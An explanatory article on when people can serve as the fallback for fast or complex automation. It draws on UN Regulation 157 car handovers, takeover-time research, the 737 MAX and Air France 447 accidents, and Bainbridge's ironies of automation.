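# Human takeover as a fallback for fast and complex automation

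## What does it mean for a person to be the fallback?

Human takeover means that a person takes over a task from automation that has failed or reached its limits. It is one kind of *fallback*, which is whatever a system's designers rely on to keep it safe when the normal automation no longer can. People have this role in airliners, power stations and cars, and regulators approve many automated systems on the understanding that someone will step in. Relying on a person is a design choice, because a machine can instead stop itself, carry on with fewer functions, or restart the part that broke. Whether it is a good choice depends on how much has to happen between the failure and the person's first useful action.

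### A car hands back the wheel

Some cars can drive themselves in slow motorway traffic. In Germany, the person behind the wheel may watch a film or read a book while the car drives at up to 60 or 95 km/h, depending on the make, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a news report from February 2026. That person might be watching a film when a truck ahead drops part of its load.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international approval rules for automated lane keeping, specifies what the car must do when it detects a situation it cannot handle. It first issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver resume driving, and any film playing on the dashboard display cuts out. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk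 manoeuvre", normally at least ten seconds after the first warning. It switches on the hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and stops in the least dangerous place it can reach.

A driver who does respond has to notice the warning, work out what is happening (where the load lies, which lane is free, who is close behind), decide what to do, and act. These steps overlap in practice, since an experienced driver will often start braking while still working out why. The *takeover time* is the interval from the warning to the person's first effective action. The action has to be effective because putting a hand on the wheel after two seconds helps little if the driver then swerves into an occupied lane. If the failure is *silent*, meaning the automation does not announce it, takeover time is measured from the failure itself, and the person has to notice the failure without help.

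The regulation's checks cover the two ends of this sequence much better than the middle. The car has to watch for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it cannot confirm at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn her, and if she does not respond for 15 seconds, it must start a handover. When she grasps the wheel in response to a transition demand, the car must also confirm from the direction of her gaze or head that she is attentive. These checks provide evidence that she is awake and looking, but not that she has understood what she is looking at, which is much harder for a camera to detect.

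### Skills, rules and knowledge

How long that middle part takes depends on the kind of thinking it requires. The standard account comes from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic research laboratory. His earlier work included designing a reactor control room and studying how technicians debug electronic circuits (*From Rasmussen to Moylan*, Surfing Complexity blog, 2026). In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), he distinguished three kinds of behaviour.

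*Skill-based* behaviour runs without conscious control, like riding a bicycle or holding a car in its lane. People usually can't say how they do it. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, such as "if this light comes on, close that valve", which may come from experience, a colleague or a manual. The person can state the rule but need not know why it works. *Knowledge-based* behaviour is needed when no skill or rule fits. The person has to spell out a goal, call up a mental model of how the system works, and test possible plans against that model, either in the head or by trial and error.

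Rasmussen's example is a single flowmeter on a control panel. An operator who is holding a flow steady just tracks the needle and adjusts, which is skill-based behavior. An operator who has shut the valve knows where the needle should rest, and if it rests somewhere else, the rule is to recalibrate the meter. If the needle is still in the wrong place after she recalibrates, the rule no longer helps, and she has to think about the pipes and what could make liquid flow past a closed valve, perhaps a leak. The needle is in the same position as before, and nothing on the panel shows that she now needs a different kind of thinking.

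People can be slow to make that switch. Rasmussen quotes testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One, Frederick, had followed the emergency procedure in taking a high gauge reading to mean that there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was in fact losing water. Another, Faust, told Congress that the crew "were still trying to determine which procedure to go by," but no procedure existed for their situation. Rasmussen argues that people find it hard to stop searching for a rule that doesn't exist, and that the search uses up time before they begin any real diagnosis.

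The diagnosis is slow too. A person can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they have to work through interconnected causes one at a time. Rasmussen adds that people following one line of reasoning seldom pause to go back and try another. He gives no timings, but his description strongly suggests that knowledge-based reasoning is the slowest of the three.

Whether a person can handle a failure by following a rule or has to reason it out from knowledge of the system depends on the person as well as the machine. An engine fire would baffle a passenger, but a pilot has a checklist for it. Training and good manuals often turn knowledge problems into rule problems, but only for failures that somebody has already met or imagined. When designers can foresee a failure well enough to write a rule for it, they can often automate the response too, so the failures left to the human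 backup are mostly unforeseen. Rasmussen opens his paper by observing that highly automated plants need people for "badly structured and probably unforeseen states of affairs" rather than for their planned functions.

### Stopping, steering and doing the work by hand

Some takeovers don't need a diagnosis, though. "Taking over" can mean at least three different acts, and people who argue about whether humans can do it sometimes have different acts in mind.

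A person can *stop* the system. The driver of the lane-keeping car can press the brake, and under the UN regulation any braking harder than the car's own takes priority. To do this sensibly, she needs to suspect that something is wrong and judge that standing still is safer than carrying on, which is not a trivial judgement on a motorway. She does not need to know whether the fault is in a camera, a map or the software.

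A person can also *steer* the system, broadly meaning to correct it while it keeps working. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, reviewed a car whose driver can nudge it through awkward situations that other systems could not handle. The driver has to see what the automation is getting wrong and have some idea of how it will respond to her correction. She can leave everything else to the car as long as she keeps watching it.

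A person can also *do the work by hand*. Once the driver of the lane-keeping car has switched its automation off, the regulation forbids the car from switching to a lesser mode that keeps driving for her. She is responsible for speed, lane position and watching the traffic behind for as long as the automation is off, so she needs to understand the whole situation. Driving is an easy case because most drivers have years of practice. Someone who must take over a chemical process that computers have always run would also need a skill that she may never have acquired.

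Regulators have run into the same ambiguity. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists draft guidance that the United Kingdom submitted in April 2026 on what an automated car should do when an official at the roadside directs traffic. The options include handing control to the person in the driving seat, having someone intervene remotely, and having the official get in and drive. Each option puts a different person in charge, with different information. A promise that "a human can always take over" means little until it is clear who would take over and what they would have to do, because many people who could stop a system could not run it.

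### Speed and complexity

Two properties of the automated system make the backup's job hard, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Speed* here means how soon harm becomes irreversible after something goes wrong. It determines the *time budget*, which is the time between the warning or failure and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the UN regulation allows for lane keeping, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. A shorter time budget leaves less time for every part of a takeover, even those that involve no thought, such as moving a foot to a pedal. Earlier warnings and drilled reactions help. At the extreme, the person plays no part in preventing the harm. If the lane-keeping car is already making an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision, the regulation lets it delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

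*Complexity* is how many interacting parts a person must understand before she can act well. It lengthens the takeover time without changing the time budget, and nearly all of the added time goes to working out what is happening. Most of the difficulty comes from the interactions, because a fault can lie in how any two parts behave together, and ten parts have 45 possible pairs while a hundred have 4,950. A drilled reaction is little use against such faults and may be the wrong one. Clearer displays can help. Calling in more experts can too, but not when a driver has only two seconds left.

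Speed and complexity don't always occur together. A burst tyre is fast and simple, while the accident at Three Mile Island was complex and, by a driver's standards, slow. It unfolded over hours, and the crew still misread it. When a system is both fast and complex, the remedies conflict, because people can only use a drilled reaction in a situation they recognise, and diagnosis takes time.

### Where the fallback passes to the machine

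*J3016* (2018), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 by the roles that the person and the machine play in driving and in the fallback. Only the middle grades are relevant here.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises throughout | The driver, at every moment |
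| 3 | The system, under stated conditions | A person who may look away but must respond to a request |
| 4 | The system, under stated conditions | The system itself |

At Level 3 the person becomes what the standard calls a "fallback-ready user". According to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this user must respond in time to a request to intervene, respond to failures elsewhere in the vehicle, and determine whether and how to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". This is close to what engineers in other fields call a *safe state*, a condition in which a system can remain without causing further harm. At Level 4 the car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, as Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains.

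A car can do all the driving and still need a person when something goes wrong. A note in SAE International's *J3016* (2016) explains that driving and fallback are separate functions, and that being able to perform one does not imply being able to perform the other. For example, a car might drive very well on the motorway but be unable to respond safely if its sensors fail.

The border between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than it looks in the table. When SAE later revised the standard, it acknowledged that a Level 3 car might have some automated fallback, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In the lane-keeping car, for example, the driver is the fallback, but if she has not taken over after ten seconds, the car becomes the fallback for her. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 keep this arrangement. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, they distinguish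 features that need a fallback user from features that do not, but even when there is such a user, the car must reach a safe condition on its own if she fails to respond.

Two carmakers have meanwhile retreated from Level 3. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reports that Mercedes suspended Drive Pilot, the first such system on sale in the United States. BMW followed, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both decisions to expensive technology that is usable in only a few situations. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that there was more to it, and describes BMW's handover problem as "managed rather than solved". That is a judgement from outside the company, and a €6,000 option that works only in slow motorway traffic might have failed without any handover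 problem. General Motors still plans an eyes-off system, starting with a 2028 Cadillac, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

Mercedes and BMW have gone back to improving Level 2 systems, where on paper there is no handover because the driver is always responsible. The UN's rules for such systems, available on EUR-Lex, warn that the better the system, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it, some to the point of mistaking it for full automation.

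### The main positions

Defenders of the human backup argue that nobody can program a response to a failure nobody has imagined, but a person who understands the system can at least try to reason about it. The opposing view, based mostly on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is that automation deprives people of the practice and awareness they would need to regain understanding in time. Many engineers conclude that machines should provide their own fallback, as a Level 4 car does.

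Proponents of a fourth position hold that a *nominal backup*, someone formally responsible for stepping in but without the time, information or authority to do it, serves mainly to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this role. The FIA, the international motoring federation, raises a milder form of this worry in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, insisting that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving.

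Some of these views are more compatible than their holders tend to admit. People could well be the best available way to handle a surprise when they have an hour to respond, but unable to help when they have only ten seconds.

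## How much time does a takeover need, and how much is there?

A takeover succeeds only if detection, diagnosis, decision and action together fit within the time budget:

takeover time ≤ time budget

Both the takeover time and the time budget vary. The same driver may respond in two seconds on one trip and in eight on the next, because she was reaching for something on the back seat. The truck ahead may drop its load 300 metres away or 60. Comparing the average takeover time with the average time budget is therefore of little use to a designer, who needs to know the probability that the takeover time will exceed the budget.

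### A worked example

Suppose that takeover times follow a *lognormal* distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve. Such times never fall below zero, and they have a long tail of slow responses, as human response times usually do. Let the median be 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. (These are illustrative values, not measurements.)

Dividing the natural logarithm of 7/3, which is 0.85, by 0.5 puts a 7-second budget 1.69 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 4.5% of people, or one in 22, lie beyond that point and miss the budget, even though the average takeover time in this example is 3.4 seconds. A 10-second budget lies 2.41 standard deviations above the middle, and about 0.8% of people miss it.

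The result depends heavily on the spread of response times. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.7 instead of 0.5, half of all drivers still respond within three seconds, but 11% now miss the 7-second budget and 4% miss the 10-second one. Variation in the budget also makes more drivers late. If budgets have a median of 7 seconds but about a third fall outside the range from 5 to 9.5 seconds, the share of late drivers rises from 4.5% to about 7%. That assumes people respond no faster when they have less time, which isn't quite true.

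Driving researchers usually measure the time budget up to the collision, but a driver has to act earlier than that to prevent it. At 130 km/h, hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 80 metres, a distance the car would otherwise cover in 2.3 seconds. If an obstacle is seven seconds ahead, a driver who can only brake therefore has about 4.7 seconds to start braking. In the worked example, 18% of drivers would take longer than that.

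### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues assembled the largest collection of measurements in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

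Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study near the bottom of the range, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign. In the study at the top, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took about a third of it. To separate such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. These are the clearest effects:

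| What changed | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Receiving a warning instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |

The handheld device adds more than four times as much delay as the visual distraction. This is partly because the driver has to put the device down and move her arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the warning. In the worked example, adding 1.33 seconds to the median would raise the share of drivers who miss a 7-second budget from 4.5% to about 17%.

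When the average takeover time was longer, the spread was usually also wider, with a correlation of 0.82. So a condition that slows the typical driver by a second will probably delay the slowest drivers by more than a second.

People take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to intervene quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with 15 seconds has no reason to grab the wheel in two. She can check her mirrors, adjust her seat and look around, which probably makes her safer. The effect levels off, though. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), drivers with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took on average 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds, respectively.

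Takeover times measured in one situation are therefore hard to apply to another. Drivers who averaged 20 seconds under a 60-second countdown may not have needed that long, and drivers who averaged 2 seconds in an emergency may have needed longer. Several experiments found that hurried drivers responded quickly but badly, braking or swerving violently, so a short takeover time can be the result of a warning that came too late.

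These measurements probably make drivers seem faster than they are, for two reasons. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and practice makes them faster. More seriously, the averages leave out participants who never reacted, because they have no takeover time, and those are the people safety engineers most want to know about. Simulators may have the opposite effect and slow drivers down, because drivers in no real danger have less reason to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their analysis cannot show how long a safe time budget is.

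### How long is long enough?

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) examined this question in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Researchers have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because drivers in one of the best-known seven-second experiments poorly understood the situation around them. Experimenters recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on speed, traffic and what they counted as a good outcome.

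The time left after the driver's first input, which Liang and colleagues call the *takeover buffer*, may be a better guide. Across the experiments they tabulate, the recommended budgets leave an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers use the buffer to brake, change lanes and steady the car. One team tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that drivers needed at least four to keep collisions below a rate the team had set in advance.

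Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time, add a buffer, and issue the warning that far ahead. They don't want the warning to come as early as possible, because drivers may treat a very early one as a false alarm. The proposal makes sense for a motorway exit on the car's map. It helps much less with a dropped load or a broken sensor, because the car can't warn of a problem before detecting it.

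The review also mentions 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. The average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so the figure may describe an alert supervisor fairly well, but we can infer little from it about how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

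### Hands on the wheel

A takeover time also depends on what the experimenter counts as taking over. The international definition measures up to "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance when her hands return to the wheel. Others measure until her first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

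Liang and colleagues prefer the second reading because the time people need to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes between easy and difficult situations, while the time to a deliberate input does vary. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex, so a driver can do it before she has any idea why she needs to take over. Before she can make a deliberate input, she has to diagnose the situation and decide what to do.

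Experiments that measure takeover time by when the driver's hands reach the wheel will underestimate the time to a first effective action. Those that use the first steering movement, a stricter measure, sometimes will too, because a driver who turns the wheel by 3 degrees may not have noticed the motorcycle beside her. Supervising automation also erodes awareness before the warning sounds, so some drivers have more to regain than others.

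### When there is no warning

All this assumes that the car asks for help, which it does not do in a silent failure.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. Each driver met six hazards that the simulated Level 2 car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and no alarm sounded. The hazard, or some clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds beforehand.

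The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 reported trials, about 15%. Drivers did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first. Lead time, meaning how long before the collision the driver acted, averaged about 1.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 0.9 seconds of lead time to stop short of an obstacle under hard braking, so many of these drivers had very little margin. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, and the researchers counted the hazard as avoided, so the trials didn't test whether the driver would have avoided a collision.

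Some of the conditions helped the drivers. They had rehearsed a silent failure shortly beforehand, none was older than 42, and most had a windscreen display showing what the car had detected or where it planned to go. They also met six failures in a single drive, which would make anyone more alert. But the experimenters deliberately chose hard cases, and a 15% failure rate in a simulator is not an estimate of the rate on the road. The experiment does show that eight seconds or more of available time can shrink to almost nothing when a person has to discover the failure herself.

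### Ten seconds in a car

Designers have to choose a number before researchers agree on one. For automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, published by the UN commission UNECE, requires the car to issue its warning early enough to give "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. The car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, but the driver isn't guaranteed that much time to take over.

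How much time the driver gets depends on the event. If the car can foresee the problem, such as the end of the motorway, it must warn the driver early enough that it can still stop before getting there if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking at the regulation's usual limit takes about 520 metres. If the problem is unforeseen, the car must warn the driver as soon as it detects the problem, and the driver has whatever time is left. After a severe failure, the car may begin its stop without the ten-second wait.

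Allowing ten seconds for a takeover is defensible. Zhang and colleagues summarise a review of 17 experiments, which reached the same figure. In the worked example, fewer than one driver in a hundred would fail to take over in that time, though across millions of handovers that would still be many drivers.

Other lawmakers have not set a number in the main text. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, in *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), defines a "transition period" within which the person must take control, and has the government set requirements for it. Regulation 157 may come to cover fewer cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) lists a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems that regulators have approved under the newer UN rules for automated driving.

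### Four seconds in a cockpit

Boeing assumed a much shorter response time for pilots of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS did this by mistake, which depended on how soon the pilots would deal with it.

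*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to counter it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, permitted both assumptions. Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

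The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for the US Congress, says federal regulators assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Fortune (2020) reports that Boeing expected crews to respond typically within that time. But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing withheld this from the FAA and its customers. One slow response proves little about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them, especially since test pilots are presumably better than most at handling faults. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reports.

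Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS and set off other alarms. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In Boeing's simulator tests, the pilots had felt the tail move and the controls grow heavy, but had none of these alarms to distract them. The NTSB mainly criticised Boeing for never examining how the alarms together would affect pilots' ability to recognise the fault and choose the right procedure.

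The flight data show that a person can act promptly and still not take over. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time, though not fully at the end. To stop the pushes altogether, they had to recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a fault with its own checklist, and switch off the motor that moved the tail. On the second flight, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, the captain first used the trim switches to counter the movement about 12 seconds after it began. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the early delay had left the aircraft badly out of trim, which made the procedure harder to carry out because the crew had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold the nose up.

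The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alarm that might accompany a fault and to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already called the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002.

### Thirty minutes in a control room

Nuclear engineers allow much more time. In Germany, Britain and several other countries, they design reactors so that operators don't need to do anything for about the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. Automatic systems shut down the chain reaction and start the emergency cooling. Operators can and often do act sooner, but engineers may not rely on this when they argue that the plant is safe. American standards have let designers count on operators earlier in some cases.

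The practice avoids relying on operators while alarms are arriving fastest and the crew understands the situation least. It doesn't measure how fast operators are. Car designers can't copy it directly, because no car can keep driving for half an hour with a failed sensor while the driver thinks.

A well-known attempt to put numbers on diagnosis comes from the same industry. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, working at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, published their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* in 1983. It estimates the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time:

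| Time since the first clear signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 (certain) |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

These values cover only diagnosis, and the crew still has to carry out the remedy. They also assume a single event. If a second one follows soon after, the handbook shifts its curve by ten minutes, and the estimate at half an hour rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

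The numbers are neat powers of ten because Swain and Guttmann relied mainly on expert judgement, as they acknowledged. Serious accidents were too rare to supply statistics. They attached wide margins to their estimates. The true value might be ten times higher or lower than the estimate at 30 minutes, and thirty times at an hour. For a first rough check of a plant, they offered a more cautious set, in which the failure rate at 30 minutes is 1 in 100. The table is best read as a record of what experienced people believed in the early 1980s. Its general shape, with almost no chance of success in the first minute and a steep improvement over the next half hour, is more believable than any single entry.

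The curve assumes that every additional ten minutes helps a crew reach a diagnosis, a weakness that better data alone would not fix. At Three Mile Island, the crew had hours but spent much of that time acting on a wrong explanation. One accident can't refute an estimate of 1 in 10,000, but it points to a kind of failure that the curve describes poorly. Extra time helps a crew much less once it believes it has found the cause.

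## Why is understanding harder to regain than the controls?

Most people can physically take back the controls in a second or two. Resuming the task is harder because it also requires practised skill and a current understanding of what the system is doing. People who supervise automation instead of doing the task themselves may lose both, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

### Bainbridge's argument

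*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case, drawing mostly on industrial processes such as chemical plants. It describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers automate whatever they can specify, which is mostly the routine work, and leave the operator the rest, including the rare hard cases.

The operator also gets less practice. Bainbridge describes studies in which process operators had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators made a few adjustments and the output settled smoothly, while beginners repeatedly overshot and corrected. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. When the plant then responds oddly, she can't easily tell whether it is broken or she has misjudged an adjustment.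 She is also probably taking over because something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary shift.

An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and see the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

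The operator also lacks what Bainbridge calls "working storage", the picture of the process that someone running a plant by hand keeps in mind. It includes the latest readings, but also predictions and half-made decisions, such as which temperature is about to rise and what to do when it does. This picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act immediately after a failure doesn't have that time.

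Asking operators to watch the automation closely doesn't ensure that they'll understand what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until compensation is no longer possible.

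Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but not for unforeseen faults. She therefore thought operators should practise general strategies for solving problems, and found it ironic that companies trained people to follow instructions and then relied on them for intelligence.

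### Lost skill and missing context

Bainbridge's argument combines the loss of skill and the loss of context, which happen at very different speeds. Skill fades over months or years, and regular practice can preserve it. Even an expert can lose context within minutes. A surgeon who walks into an operation halfway through has all her skill but almost no context. She needs a briefing, clear displays and some time to look around, and more practice wouldn't help her much.

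Slides from SA Technologies, a company led by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divide the problem of missing context into detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in. An alarm can greatly help an operator detect a failure while doing almost nothing to help them understand the system's state.

The same difficulty is appearing at sea, where some planned ships will have operators on shore who step in only when the ship alerts them. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that the unsafe actions such operators might take are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Their finding comes from analysing what could go wrong, because such ships have little accident history.

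*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants solved navigation problems about a car journey with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. The five conditions ranged from people making every decision unaided to the program making every decision. In the three conditions between these, the program advised, acted only with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide alone.

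In Endsley and Kiris's study, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as those who worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant. People with intermediate levels of automation generally did better than those with full automation. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

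This experiment provides good evidence about missing context but little about lost skill, because the participants had only just learned the task and had no long-practised skill to lose. The harm was also fairly mild, since they could still make decisions, only more slowly.

Later results were more mixed. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people work on a simulated control task during which the automation failed several times. People recovered less well when the machine had been carrying out the actions for them, but they were more aware of the situation when the machine chose among the options, perhaps because this freed some of their attention. The effect of automation may depend on which part of the work people give up, as well as how much.

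### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. Of the two copilots, one was flying and the other was monitoring. Ice crystals probably then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, gives the timings:

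| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying pilot says he has the controls and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speed readings. |
| 0:31 | The speed display on the left recovers. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
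| 1:32 | The monitoring pilot takes control, and the other takes it back almost immediately. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2:12 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

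The flying pilot had the controls within moments of the disconnection, but neither copilot had an explanation for it. The aircraft's computers had detected inconsistent speed readings, but the cockpit display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of some protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The monitoring pilot read out these messages in a disorganised way, and BEA thinks the messages may have led the crew to suspect a much more complicated failure.

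The pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier. In the simulator, though, the speed readings had gone wrong without the flood of messages, and the crew never connected that exercise with what they were seeing. In Rasmussen's terms, they had a rule but didn't recognise that it applied.

The pilots died in the crash, so BEA can only suggest why the flying pilot kept raising the nose. He may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since at one point he turned to the speedbrakes and reduced thrust, and the shaking and wind noise could have given him that impression. Guidance bars on his display disappeared and came back, at times indicating that he should pitch up. He may also have thought the aircraft couldn't stall, which is true when all its protections are working. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time before the continuous stall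 warning, so he may not have registered the stall warning.

Acting without understanding the situation, the monitoring pilot switched the source of his colleague's speed display just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the loss of that reading. About a minute after the disconnection, the original fault had cleared and all three speed displays agreed again, but the aircraft was entering a stall that the crew did not recognise. Later, the readings became invalid again and the stall warning stopped. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the readings and the warning returned, so the correct action could easily have looked like a mistake.

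The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, far more than either copilot, but his experience could not make up for missing the first minute and a half. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. BEA says he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, and there was no time.

The accident also fits Bainbridge's account of skill. The copilots had practised stalls only at lower altitudes, in exercises where they expected the warning, and airline pilots had almost no opportunity to fly by hand at cruising altitude. After the disconnection, the aircraft needed moderate corrections to keep its wings level and hardly any to its pitch, but the flying pilot made large corrections to both.

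The idea that supervisors stop paying attention fits this accident less well. The copilots had been discussing the weather and had changed course about two minutes before the autopilot disconnected. Other crews had also lost their speed readings at cruising altitude without losing the aircraft. But some of them had dismissed brief stall warnings as false, and the BEA thought other crews might well ignore such warnings too, which matters in judging how much to blame this crew.

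### Does more automation make failures worse?

An accident and a few experiments can't show that handing more of a task to a machine generally makes its failures worse. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work of gathering and interpreting information, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

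They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how consistently one thing rises or falls with another. The degree of automation had an average correlation with performance of 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. More automation therefore tended to improve performance until the automation failed, and then to worsen it. Researchers nicknamed this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder, as Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

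The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared a system that interpreted information with one that also selected actions. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Choosing an action apparently keeps people more involved than reading an analysis does. The figure rests on very few experiments, though, since only nine of the 18 tested how people coped with a complete breakdown.

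Rank correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size. A machine that slows people's response to a failure by half a second could produce the same correlation as one that leaves them unable to respond. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

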